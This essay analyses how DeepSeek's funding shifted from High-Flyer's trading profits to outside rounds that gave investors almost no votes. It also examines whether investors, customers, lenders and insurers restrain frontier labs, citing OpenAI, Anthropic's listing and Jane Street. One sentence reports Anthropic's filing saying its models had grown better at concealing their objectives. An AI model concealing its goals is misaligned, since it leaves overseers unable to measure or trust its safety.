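For about three years, the trading firm High-Flyer covered the costs that DeepSeek's own revenue did not, though its risk controls may never have applied to the lab. DeepSeek then raised more than 150 billion yuan (about $23 billion) in two funding rounds between June and October 2026. Nearly all of that money came with no known power over the lab.

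### Money and control

A lab is self-funded if its founders and its trading parent pay every cost that its own sales don't cover. DeepSeek was self-funded until June 2026. Its research money came from High-Flyer's research and development budget, according to Bloomberg.

Most investors in a young company receive control rights, such as votes, a board seat or a veto over a sale. Money determines how many chips a lab can use and how long it can run at a loss, while control rights determine who can replace the chief executive or stop a project. An investor with shares but no votes can decline to invest in the next round, but can't change what the lab does with the money it already has.

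A self-funded lab has neither, so it can spend only what its owner can afford and answers only to that owner.

### What High-Flyer earned in a very good year

In January 2026, after its 56.6% year, High-Flyer managed about $10 billion. If clients owned all of it and paid the usual 1% of assets and 20% of gains, then

fees = money at the start of the year × (1% + 20% × return).

Starting from $10 billion, High-Flyer would have earned about $1.23 billion. But Adesina's *DeepSeek Founder Liang Wenfeng's Hedge Fund Soars 57% in 2025* gives an outside estimate of only "over $700 million" on the same terms.

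Most of the gap probably comes from when the $10 billion was measured. If that was the total at the end of 2025, it already included the year's gains, and the funds started the year with about $6.4 billion (10 ÷ 1.566). The fees would then be about $790 million, including $720 million from the 20% share of gains, so $1.2 billion is a ceiling.

Even the $6.4 billion is uncertain. High-Flyer had around 60 billion yuan in January 2025, and a gain of 56.6% would have turned that into 94 billion. A year later the reported total was only "over 70 billion". Either clients withdrew a lot of money or one of the totals is wrong. The fees may also have been lower, because High-Flyer's main funds aim to beat a share index, and some funds of that type charge their 20% only on gains above the index.

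But the estimate leaves out High-Flyer's profit on its own money, which could be much larger than the fees. The table starts from an assumed $6.4 billion at the beginning of the year and shows how much the result depends on who owned that money.

| Share owned by High-Flyer itself | Income in 2025 (56.6% gain) | Income in a year with a 10% loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.8 billion | $0.06 billion |
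| Half | $2.2 billion | –$0.3 billion |
| All | $3.6 billion | –$0.6 billion |

These amounts are before salaries, bonuses and tax, and Liang shares what remains with High-Flyer's other owners. The whole industry also had an unusually good year in 2025, when Chinese quantitative funds returned 30.5% on average. At that return, High-Flyer would have earned about $450 million in fees on the same client money.

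A leading American lab needs far more money than High-Flyer's estimated fees would provide. In September 2025 The Information reported that OpenAI expected to spend about $17 billion more than it would earn in 2026. High-Flyer's fees would cover less than a twentieth of that. At $2 per chip per hour, they would pay to rent about 45,000 H100s for a year, while SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 alone has the capacity of about 1.1 million H100s.

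### What the $6 million figure leaves out

Adesina also compares High-Flyer's fees with the "less than $6 million" that DeepSeek reportedly needed to develop its model. That figure covers only one training run, so the comparison doesn't show that the fund could have paid for the lab a hundred times over.

The $5.58 million figure comes from DeepSeek's own paper on V3. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for China, and DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour. Pre-training took about 96% of the hours, and the rest went to teaching the model to handle longer texts and to post-training. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, so training took just under two months.

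The paper states that this total excludes earlier research and experiments. The total also excludes salaries and the computers that answer users' questions. Renting chips for two months is also not enough to build a lab. Patel and colleagues, the chip analysts, estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history, though it shared chips with High-Flyer.

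Liang has since given a better guide to the cost of the whole lab. In a transcript of his May 2026 talk to prospective investors, which spread online, he says that annual revenue of $1 billion would cover all of DeepSeek's expenses, including research, according to 虎嗅's *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”* (2026). Speech-recognition software produced the transcript and DeepSeek has not confirmed it, so individual numbers may be wrong. But 李 and 温 (2026), in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, report that an institutional investor in DeepSeek vouched for the content.

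DeepSeek's revenue was then $400 million to $500 million a year, according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Prepares for $71 Billion IPO Amid Rising Valuation* (2026). If both figures are right, Liang needed another $500 million to $600 million a year. High-Flyer's 2025 fees might just have covered that, but the roughly $60 million in fees from a losing year would have covered only about a tenth of it.

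Larger models would widen the gap. V3 has 671 billion parameters in total, and Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) reports an analyst's view that DeepSeek is already training models with more than 2 trillion. The analyst expects some Chinese models to reach about 10 trillion in 2027, roughly 15 times the size of V3. If the parameters used for each token and the amount of training text both grew in proportion, training would take about 220 times as much computation. At V3's price per operation, a single run would then cost about $1.2 billion. If only the parameters grew, it would cost about $83 million. The real figure is probably in between, and the lab would also have to pay for the experiments that precede the run.

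### How DeepSeek's self-funding ended

DeepSeek opened talks with outside investors in April 2026 at a valuation of around $10 billion and closed the round in June at above $50 billion.

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount raised | About 51 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) | About 105.5 billion yuan ($15.7 billion) |
| Value of DeepSeek afterwards | Nearly 400 billion yuan | About 615.5 billion yuan |
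| Stake sold | About 13%, including 5% to Liang | 17.3% |
| Largest contributors | Liang, 20 billion yuan; Tencent, 10 billion; the battery maker CATL and related funds, 5 billion | Tencent and CATL-backed funds, about 10 billion yuan each |
| Votes for outside investors | None, except for one state fund | Not disclosed |

Jiang (2026) reports in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang paid his 20 billion yuan with his own money. That is almost $3 billion, nearly four times High-Flyer's estimated fees for 2025. If all of it came from trading, it must have included profits on his own holdings or savings from earlier years.

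The other investors accepted unusual terms. Nearly all of them put their money into a limited partnership, which then bought the DeepSeek shares. In a limited partnership, the manager makes the decisions and the other partners supply money in return for a share of the profits. Liang manages this one, so he votes its shares. The investors get early access to financial information and the first chance to invest in later rounds, according to 金融界's *传DeepSeek拟登陆科创板，聘请中信证券筹备IPO* (2026). They also can't sell for five years, 投资界 reported.

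The lock-up matters because shareholders without a vote usually protest by selling. A fund that decided in 2027 that DeepSeek had become reckless could neither outvote Liang nor sell its shares. It could decline to invest again, but that is a weak threat when others are waiting to invest. One venture capital firm could have joined the June round by proving within a day that it had 2 billion yuan available, but it missed the deadline.

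The exception was the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, a state fund that bought its shares directly and kept its vote. It paid about 980 million yuan, which would have given it roughly 0.25% of the company. This vote is probably among the least important of the Chinese government's many ways to influence DeepSeek.

DeepSeek has published even less about the October round. Registration records show that the new money went through another partnership, Hangzhou Chengyan, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. The partners include two state-owned phone companies, China Mobile and China Telecom. The records list their contributions but not their voting rights.

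Even with full voting rights, the outsiders could not overrule Liang. The June investors' stake shrank to a little over 6% when DeepSeek issued the October shares, so the two groups together own about 24%. Under Chinese company law, major changes such as rewriting a company's articles or merging it with another need two thirds of the votes, so shareholders need more than a third to block one.

### Why Liang took the money

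According to 投资界, Liang had turned investors away for years because he expected them to interfere with DeepSeek's strategy and rush it into sales and a stock market listing. The June terms took away most of investors' power to do this, but that doesn't explain why he wanted outside money.

The simplest explanation is that DeepSeek needs more computing power. Liang told investors in May that it had the equivalent of about 20,000 Hopper chips, roughly a tenth of what the American leaders had. Patel and colleagues had estimated 50,000 for DeepSeek and High-Flyer together, but they counted each weaker chip as a full one. DeepSeek is now building a large data centre at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia, and Global Times reports that the October round was mainly to pay for computing power. That round alone raised about 20 times High-Flyer's estimated fees for 2025, which was an excellent year for the firm.

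Liang's staff also needed a believable price for their options, which High-Flyer could not give them. DeepSeek had no current share price because it had no outside investors, and 金融界 reports that its employees' options risked being worth nothing. Liang could have announced a valuation himself, but employees would have had little reason to believe it until someone else bought shares at that price.

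Meanwhile, staff at rival labs were getting rich. Zhipu, another Chinese AI developer, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 at HK$116.20 a share, and the price later reached HK$2,980. An employee with options on $100,000 of Zhipu shares at the listing price would have gained nearly $2.5 million at the peak. MiniMax had also listed, and Moonshot had filed confidentially to list. Larger companies were offering cash as well as shares. ByteDance offered one of R1's main researchers nearly 100 million yuan in total, or about $14 million.

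This counts against the idea that a self-funded lab escapes commercial pressure. DeepSeek had no investors to satisfy, but Liang still had to keep his researchers happy, and his competitors' investors had made them expensive to retain.

The same pressures have now brought DeepSeek close to a stock-market listing. Liang hopes to use the proceeds to give key researchers better share awards, according to 鞭牛士's *消息称DeepSeek已聘请中信证券进行上市辅导，冲刺IPO* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. In June the Shanghai stock exchange had said it would support listings by good AI model companies with little revenue so far.

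金融界's *知情人士证实DeepSeek备战科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调* (2026) reported that by September the brokerage CITIC Securities was examining DeepSeek's business and accounts, but the two had not yet signed an agreement for the coaching that Chinese companies usually need before applying to list. As of October, the listing was expected in early 2027, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal. A CITIC company also invested about 8 billion yuan in the October funding round, so the group preparing the listing stands to gain from it as a shareholder.

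### How quickly trading income can disappear

Self-funding also exposes a lab to its parent's bad years. High-Flyer had one in 2021, when its AI mistimed some trades and performed poorly during large price swings. The firm's assets then fell by more than a third from a peak of over $12 billion, Bloomberg reported. Fees fall faster than assets after a loss, because the fund has no gains to take a share of. Many funds must also recover past losses before they can charge their 20% share of gains again, and a fund that has lost 10% needs a gain of about 11% to recover.

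Liang founded DeepSeek in 2023, when High-Flyer was smaller than at its peak. The lab could start anyway because the firm had already bought its 10,000 A100s, and a small research team cost little to run. A fall in income would do much more damage to a lab that needed new chips every year.

Jane Street shows the same risk on a far larger scale. The firm earned $39.6 billion in trading revenue in 2025, including $15.5 billion in the last three months, according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026). It then made a record $16.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026 but lost about $15 billion in July, according to 财联社's *美量化巨头被曝，单月巨亏150亿美元* (2026).

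The loss is well sourced for a private company. Sen (2026), in *Jane Street took $15 billion hit in July tied to Situational Awareness*, reported it for Reuters, citing two people familiar with the matter. Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez (2026), in *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month in a decade*, reported the same figure for Bloomberg and quoted an internal note in which a partner, Turner Batty, wrote, "July was a bad month."

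The two reports differ on the cause of the loss. Sen attributes all of it to Jane Street's exposure to Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that had bet heavily on AI shares. Doherty and colleagues say that investment caused only part of the loss, and that Jane Street also lost money on bets in Asian stock markets. Their account is more likely, since Jane Street said its stake in the fund had only returned to its value at the start of the year.

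Jane Street could absorb the setback in July. Its trading revenue for 2026 remained above $40 billion after that month, more than in the whole of 2025. Batty told staff that the firm had cut back its risk-taking, but it went ahead with its Oklahoma data centre in August.

The cause of the loss matters more than its size. Much of Jane Street's recent revenue has come from the rising value of its stakes in other companies, including Anthropic and the cloud company CoreWeave. The firm counts those gains as revenue before it sells the shares, so it can't spend them directly on chips, and they can vanish when AI shares fall. A lab that relied on such a parent could lose its funding just as investor-funded labs were also struggling to raise money.

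A proprietary trading firm may also borrow instead of paying for everything with its owners' money. In August Jane Street was preparing to issue $14.6 billion of bonds, partly to pay for technology, and had to tell prospective lenders about July.

### Whether a patient owner is a careful one

The best argument for self-funding is that it lets a lab delay a release. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion a year, earns $450 million, and wants three more months to test a model. If its costs stay the same and the new model would not have earned anything at first, it needs about $140 million to cover the delay. An owner with a profitable trading firm can provide that money, while a start-up with six months' cash left might have to ask investors for more before it had anything new to show them.

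DeepSeek has shown this kind of patience. Millions of people began using its chatbot after R1 came out, and a company that needed revenue would have tried hard to keep them. Liang told investors that DeepSeek put little effort into these users and at one point hardly wanted to keep serving them. He compared the consumer business to sesame seeds, with a watermelon still to come, and said a full turn to commerce was probably very far off.

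In 2024 Liang said DeepSeek's prices were only slightly above cost, but by May 2026 he was setting them so that new equipment paid for itself in ten months. He described this as roughly a sixfold profit, which would fit equipment that lasts about five years. He also said he could double the price without losing many customers, so he is still giving up some income. The Chinese outlet elsewhere别处发生 (2026), in *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？*, quotes him as saying that DeepSeek has always been commercialising but has never made commercialisation its goal.

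Liang called restraint a commercial consideration and said it made DeepSeek more likely to achieve AGI, so his patience about money should not be mistaken for caution about danger. He wants the next model to be useful first to DeepSeek's own developers, because he thinks that is the fastest way to AGI. He said later models might do everything people can, including build more advanced AI. Many safety researchers consider building AI that can do that one of the most dangerous things a lab could attempt. Liang doesn't need customers or a product launch to attempt it, and freedom from commercial pressure leaves him more time and computing power for it.

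The opposing argument is that nobody can stop a self-funding owner. That was close to true of DeepSeek's funding before June 2026, when no outsider could withhold money or vote against Liang. An owner in his position could delay a model for a year over a risk that investors would have dismissed, or ignore a risk that would have alarmed them. Self-funding therefore makes a lab's safety depend heavily on one person's judgement, and trading profits are no evidence that this judgement is good.

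The owner has less freedom than either argument implies. High-Flyer could support a lab doing long-term research in 2025, but might not have been able to after another year like 2021. Competition for staff also pushed Liang towards investors even when trading was going well.

Outside money has made Liang freer for now. DeepSeek plans to spend much more than the $1 billion a year he mentioned in May, but even at $5 billion a year, the $23 billion from the two rounds would last more than four years if DeepSeek earned nothing and High-Flyer contributed nothing. A rule based only on whether a lab has outside capital would count DeepSeek as more accountable since June, although Liang now has far more money and, as far as anyone has disclosed, investors have gained almost no votes they could use against him.

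A listing could reduce that freedom even if it gave the public no extra votes. DeepSeek's researchers would see the value of their shares change every day, and if a long delay to a model lowered the share price, they might be more likely to accept a job offer from a rival.

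## How investors, customers and lenders are meant to restrain AI labs

A lab that answers only to its founder is a special worry only if outsiders make other labs safer. The argument that they do has three premises:

1. Investors, customers, lenders and insurers have a hold on AI labs, because they can withhold something the labs need.
2. They use that hold to promote safety.
3. The hold is strong enough to change what the labs do.

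The argument fails if any one of these is false. An investor who could stop a reckless launch but wants it to go ahead won't restrain the lab, and neither will a worried customer whose business the lab doesn't need.

### Proposals that rely on outsiders

Cihon, Schuett and Baum (2021), in *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest*, give an early and cautious version of the argument. They describe nine groups that can influence how a company governs its AI. Investors and business partners are only some of these groups, which also include managers, staff, the media and governments. They doubt that shareholder votes will achieve much.

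Later proposals give outsiders a larger role. *15 levers to influence frontier ai companies* suggests making investment conditional on safety, attaching requirements to purchases and tying the price of insurance to safety. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) appeals to the big asset managers, pension funds and sovereign wealth funds, which have trillions of dollars at stake in frontier AI. It also proposes that buyers include governance questions in their purchasing rules, so that suppliers must answer them to win a contract. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) goes furthest and would make insurance the main means of enforcing AI rules.

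### What shareholders can do

A shareholder who thinks a lab is reckless can complain to its managers, propose a resolution, try to replace directors, sue, or sell. Replacing directors is the most powerful option because the board appoints the chief executive, but it is expensive and rare. Activist investors ran 205 campaigns in 2019 and won only 76 board seats, according to a count cited by Cihon and colleagues. Resolutions are cheaper, but most fail, and companies can usually ignore the ones that pass, as Insurance Journal (2026) points out.

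Shareholders' early attempts to restrain AI went badly. Investors in Alphabet, Google's parent, proposed a board committee on risks to society. The proposal failed partly because the founders, who hold most of the votes with a minority of the shares, did not support it. Amazon's shareholders rejected a 2019 resolution to end sales of its facial recognition software to governments and a 2020 resolution calling for an independent study of the software's harms. Amazon stopped selling the software to police in June 2020 anyway, after mass protests against police violence.

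Large investors have kept pressing for more disclosure about AI oversight. Nolan (2026), in *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*, reports that in June 2026 a group managing $1.15 trillion pressed Alphabet to explain how it monitors governments' use of its cloud and AI services. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the world's largest, backed the request. Alphabet's founders had enough votes to defeat it even if every other shareholder had agreed. The consultancy Sodali (2026), in *Investor Expectations and Company Disclosures on Governance of AI*, reviewed the policies of 65 large investment managers and concluded that they expect more on AI oversight than company boards disclose.

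Investors may not share safety researchers' priorities. *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) found that most AI-related shareholder proposals dealt with social matters such as child safety, misinformation and jobs. These are real harms, but they are not the catastrophes that most frontier AI proposals aim to prevent.

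Shareholder resolutions on AI are also often about money. The American activist group SOC Investment Group has filed resolutions at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle asking what the companies are earning from AI, though its web page *Artificial Intelligence* notes that even the leading labs acknowledge possible existential risks. In the Amazon resolution, SOC Investment Group (2026) points out that the company's shares fell 7% after its third-quarter capital spending exceeded analysts' estimates by nearly $19 billion. Such pressure could slow data centre construction, and therefore the labs, without anyone involved thinking about safety.

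Other investors push the opposite way. Dixon, Ryan and colleagues (2026) report in *Investor Activists Are Now Targeting Your AI Strategy* that activists are targeting companies that adopt AI too slowly to capture the savings. Many of those companies are potential customers of the labs, and their managers will find it hard to hold out for a safer model when shareholders want AI this year.

### When OpenAI's investors stepped in

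The clearest case of investors overpowering a lab's board came in November 2023, when OpenAI's investors used their power to bring back the chief executive the directors had just dismissed.

OpenAI's investors had no formal say in the board's decision to dismiss Sam Altman. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and its directors had a duty to the nonprofit's mission of making AGI benefit humanity, not to anyone's profits. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no board seat, and it learned of the dismissal only minutes before the public did.

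But Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to its technology. Three days after the dismissal, it offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him. This made the employees' threat to resign far more credible, because they would have had jobs, chips and access to the models they had built. Another investor, Thrive Capital, was due to lead a sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the crisis had put that sale in doubt. The board gave way within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal left, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the new board.

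Accounts differ on how much the dismissal had to do with safety. A law firm that investigated for the new board concluded that concerns about product safety had not caused it. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The investors, who had no vote, may therefore not have overruled a safety decision, but they did remove most of the directors who had tried to hold the chief executive to account.

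Investors have also attached conditions to their funding of OpenAI, though the best-known condition was about getting a legal structure that suited them. In 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion investment that it could reduce if OpenAI had not restructured as a more conventional company by the end of the year. OpenAI finished restructuring that October. The safety terms in that deal came from public officials rather than investors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who had to be satisfied with the change, obtained a promise that directors would consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions.

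### What Anthropic's stock-market listing changed

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 and gave the buyers almost no control. Its earlier investors also had little. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the blogger loops (2026), describes a seven-seat board on which investors with preferred shares chose one director. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, chose four, and holders of common shares chose the other two, who were both founders.

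Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares, sets out the new arrangement. The trust still elects a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on nearly everything else, including the remaining directors, so outside investors apparently no longer control any seat. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Anthropic warns ordinary shareholders in the filing that they generally can't affect the outcome of any vote. If most of the founders could not agree, the public would gain influence, because the founders' share would then be voted in the same proportions as the public's shares.

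Investors have largely accepted such terms elsewhere. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States had more than one class of shares. Lichtenberg cites data since 1980 in which technology companies with multiple share classes beat similar stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years of trading, so a fund that refused to buy them would have given up substantial returns.

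The founders' extra votes might make Anthropic safer. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the votes were meant to protect the founders from shareholder pressure. Shareholders might well have pressed for faster launches, but the votes would also protect founders who became reckless, unless the trust stopped them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, which he considers a good governance body but not a safety body.

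Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its owners' profits against the interests of people it affects and a stated public purpose. Delaware law gives shareholders of a listed benefit corporation an unusual right to sue to enforce that duty if they hold $2 million of its shares, which is about 24,100 shares at the offering price of $83. Shareholders who sued would probably lose, because the law protects directors who made an informed and disinterested decision that a sensible person could approve.

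Shareholders gained more information about AI labs than power over them. American securities law requires companies that sell shares to the public to disclose their main risks, and buyers can sue if a company leaves out something important. Anthropic devoted about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in its S-1 filing to risks, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The company wrote that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that its models had become better at concealing their objectives, which could make their safety harder to measure. By contrast, Cihon and colleagues found in 2021 that AI took up only a small part of the risk disclosures at Google, Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft.

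Anthropic also had to keep the disclosures up to date. Its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the speed of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic amended a filing to say it "may imminently meet" this threshold, then amended it again on 10 November to say it had decided the threshold was met. Anthropic based that decision on the models it expected to build. A report dated the day before had judged that its newest model did not itself meet the threshold. Anthropic publishes a lot about risk and might have announced the broader judgement even without a listing, but the law left it little choice about the timing.

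Risk disclosures have a serious weakness. A company that warns of a danger is harder to sue over it later, so its lawyers have good reason to list every risk and little reason to say how likely each one is. Mowshowitz found the filing long but evasive, and thought Anthropic had played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety.

The warnings don't seem to have put buyers off. *Anthropic prices initial public offering* (Anthropic, 2026) announced the sale of 980 million shares at $83, and the price rose on the first day of trading. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Some buyers may have trusted Anthropic to manage the risks. But other labs would not conclude from this sale that admitting their technology is dangerous makes it hard to raise money.

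### What customers ask for

A customer can refuse to buy from a lab or set conditions on the purchase. For example, a bank could require a lab to report serious incidents within a day and let outside testers examine each model. If enough banks required the same terms, meeting them for every customer would cost the lab less than losing the banks' business.

Customers have changed labs' behaviour when their own interests were at stake. In March 2023, after complaints from software developers, OpenAI stopped training its models by default on data that business customers sent through its API. A bank wants its own data kept private, but it has much less reason to pay extra for a model that is less likely to help a stranger attack a power station, since most of the benefit goes to other people.

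The customers who left or hesitated in 2026 seem to have had ordinary complaints. Anthropic's revenue grew about 45% in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz considered slow for the company. He attributed this mainly to models that users disliked, data retention problems and strong competition from OpenAI.

Cihon and colleagues note that the largest AI companies often have the bargaining power to dictate terms. The best examples they give are of companies restraining customers, as when Microsoft refused to install facial recognition on a California police agency's cameras.

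The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic also began when a lab restricted a customer, but this customer was powerful enough to retaliate. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which can keep a company's products out of military contracts.

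Anthropic went to court, and in August a federal district court ruled that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech. But in September a divided appeals court in Washington upheld the designation. The rulings concerned parallel designations under different laws, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The appeals judges accepted the argument that a supplier able to influence how its models behave could be a security risk. The Pentagon's supporters can also reasonably say that an elected government, not a private company, should decide how its army fights.

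This customer used its leverage to demand fewer restrictions. Anthropic kept them, and its revenue continued to grow. According to Nolan's account of the filing, Anthropic warned that the dispute might still lead other customers to delay purchases or ask for extra contract protections. A smaller lab that depended on the contract might have given in, so customer pressure could make a lab less safe.

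### Why lenders might want caution

In theory, lenders should be more cautious than shareholders, because they get no more than their money back no matter how well a lab does. For example, a lab worth $100 billion might owe $30 billion. If it launches a barely tested model, it has an even chance of being worth $200 billion or $10 billion.

| | Lab waits | Launch succeeds | Launch fails | Average if it launches |
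|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | $70 billion | $170 billion | $0 | $85 billion |
| Lenders | $30 billion | $30 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion |

On average, shareholders gain $15 billion from the gamble and lenders lose $10 billion. A lender can guard against this with covenants, which are promises the borrower makes in the loan agreement. If the borrower breaks one, the lender can demand early repayment or charge more. Most covenants limit further borrowing or require the borrower to keep enough cash, but a covenant could equally require an outside safety test before each launch.

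Sustainability-linked loans are a precedent for safety covenants. Their interest rate falls if the borrower meets environmental targets and rises if it doesn't, usually by only a few hundredths of a percentage point. On a $10 billion loan, 0.05 points is worth $5 million a year, far too little to make a leading lab delay a model. A safety covenant would need a much harsher penalty, and Cihon and colleagues think lenders are badly placed to insist on one because a company can borrow from someone else.

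Lenders to data centres are further removed from what a lab does. They often lend to the company that owns the building and rents it to the lab, with the building, the chips and the rental contract as security. The loan is safe as long as the lab pays its rent, even if it behaves recklessly, and if the lab fails, the owner can look for another tenant. Loan agreements are also usually private, so outsiders would struggle to find out whether a lender had ever asked about AI safety.

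Large fixed payments may push a lab to hurry. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic has promised to spend $895.4 billion on computing power, or about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate of $17 billion a quarter. These are mostly promises to suppliers, not loans, but the bills fall due even if the company holds a model back. Anthropic can afford a delay for now. It had $131 billion in hand before the listing, by Mowshowitz's reading, and the sale added about $79 billion before fees. If its revenue stopped growing, the payments would give it a strong reason to launch on time.

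### Why insurers might do better, and why they haven't yet

Insurers have a better reason than shareholders or lenders to care about harm to other people, because they pay for it. They can inspect a company, charge less if it is careful, and refuse to cover it if it isn't. Some already require businesses to take basic precautions against hackers before selling them cyber insurance.

Insurance could also correct the weak incentive that a firm has when an accident would cost more than it owns. Take the earlier example of the firm that refused to spend $20 million to remove a 1% chance of a $100 billion accident, for which it had a one in four chance of having to pay. Now suppose the law requires it to carry $50 billion of insurance. If the insurer charges the expected cost of claims, the safeguard cuts the premium by

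1% × 25% × $50 billion = $125 million,

and the firm buys it.

Insurers can reward safeguards with lower premiums only if they can tell whether a firm really has them. If they can't, they charge careful and careless firms the same, and a firm that no longer bears its own losses may take less care than before, which economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's inspections and pricing outweigh moral hazard. It finds that some insurers have paid for safety research or enforced their own safety codes, while others have cut prices to win business or encouraged clients to treat safety requirements as a formality and hide information.

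Trout thinks that frontier AI is a promising field for insurance but that the market won't produce the right kind by itself. He proposes a law requiring the main developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised insurer that they own together. Each lab would then help pay for the others' accidents, which would give it a reason to watch the other labs. He would not let a lab meet the requirement with an insurer that it alone owns, because nobody independent would be checking the lab. Trout works for a company that insures AI, which gives him an interest in the idea, though he says his employer did not fund the research.

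An earlier proposal, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024), uses nuclear power as its model. American reactor operators have had to carry insurance for decades, and their insurers inspect the plants. Under the proposal, an AI developer would be liable for a catastrophe even if nobody proved negligence, and would be the only party liable, up to a fixed limit. In the example above, making liability certain would raise the saving from $125 million to $500 million.

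Pricing is the hardest part of insuring against an AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the risk of car crashes from millions of past claims, but no AI model has yet caused a catastrophe. Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might not have enough capacity to cover one. A fixed limit on payouts would make cover possible, but the developer would then have less reason to prevent harm above the limit.

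For now, some insurers are moving to limit their cover for AI. In late 2025, WR Berkley and Great American sought approval from American regulators to exclude AI claims from some business policies. Verisk, whose standard wording many insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer has no reason to inspect for a risk it has excluded. The exclusions may still affect AI suppliers indirectly, since a business without cover for AI mistakes could ask its supplier to accept the liability.

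*AI Deployment Authorisation* argues that a system without insurers' approval would be commercially unusable. That would be true only if the law or most customers required insurance. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the quarter before it warned that full insurance cover for a catastrophe might not exist.

### The standard for judging a self-funded lab

Most labs depend on outsiders, but much less once they are rich. A start-up with six months' cash and an investor on its board has to listen to that investor. Anthropic has enough money to last for years and founders who can outvote its shareholders, and DeepSeek has taken billions from investors who mostly have no votes.

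The weakest premise is that outsiders use their influence over labs to promote safety. Some investors ask about harm to the public, but the most forceful interventions had other aims. OpenAI's investors wanted its chief executive reinstated, and the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions. Insurers would have the best reason to demand safety if the law required labs to buy enough cover, but it doesn't yet.

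Outsiders have reversed a board's decision and helped reshape a company, but no shareholder vote or insurance policy is known to have made a frontier lab test a model for longer or hold one back.

A self-funded lab therefore avoids less restraint than the argument suggests, and it may also face less pressure to hurry. Self-funding more clearly reduces what the public learns. Anthropic had to disclose in November that it had crossed one of its own safety thresholds, but a private lab funded by its founder would have had no share buyers to inform.

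## Which outside pressures reach a lab inside a trading firm

A trading firm with no outside shareholders still depends on other companies. It borrows from banks and bondholders, settles its trades through clearing houses, and buys or rents chips from suppliers. Any of them could restrain the firm's AI research, but only if they can find out what the research involves, care about the danger, and can do something the firm would want to avoid.

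Jane Street is a good test case because so much about its debts and suppliers is public. There is no sign that it is building a general-purpose model, but suppose it trained one for internal use and the model turned out to be very good at breaking into other companies' networks.

### Owners and clients

The people who run the firm would find out first. According to the web page *Jane Street Capital*, a group of 30 or 40 senior executives informally leads Jane Street, and everyone's pay depends on the profits of the whole firm. The executives could stop the project the same day, and an expensive accident would hurt all of them. In a group that size, somebody might well object. But they are insiders, so this is not the outside pressure discussed in governance proposals.

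Jane Street trades its own money, so it has no fund clients who could withdraw. High-Flyer still had fund clients in late 2024, and they can read about DeepSeek's models in the news, but they have little reason to withdraw over a model while their returns are good. Two Sigma's assets reached a record despite an SEC penalty and years of fighting between its founders.

### What Jane Street and Hudson River Trading owe

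Jane Street borrows a lot. Its long-term debt was about $10.7 billion in the spring of 2025, compared with almost $30 billion of its owners' capital, according to The DESK's *Jane Street issues US$1.35 billion bond*. In August 2026 it issued $14.6 billion of new notes, mostly to replace about $11.1 billion of older loans and bonds. The interest rates are 7.294% on notes due in 2031, 7.686% on notes due in 2033 and 8.088% on notes due in 2036, according to The DESK's *Jane Street launches giant bond issuance* (2026). Interest on the new notes must therefore be between $1.06 billion and $1.18 billion a year, at most 3% of the firm's 2025 trading revenue.

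Hudson River Trading's known debt is smaller. In October 2024 it took out a $2.35 billion loan due in 2030 to replace an older one of $2.1 billion, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Hudson River Trading LLC's New Term Loan B Rated 'BB-'* (2024). It has signed cloud contracts worth billions, so it may have borrowed more since.

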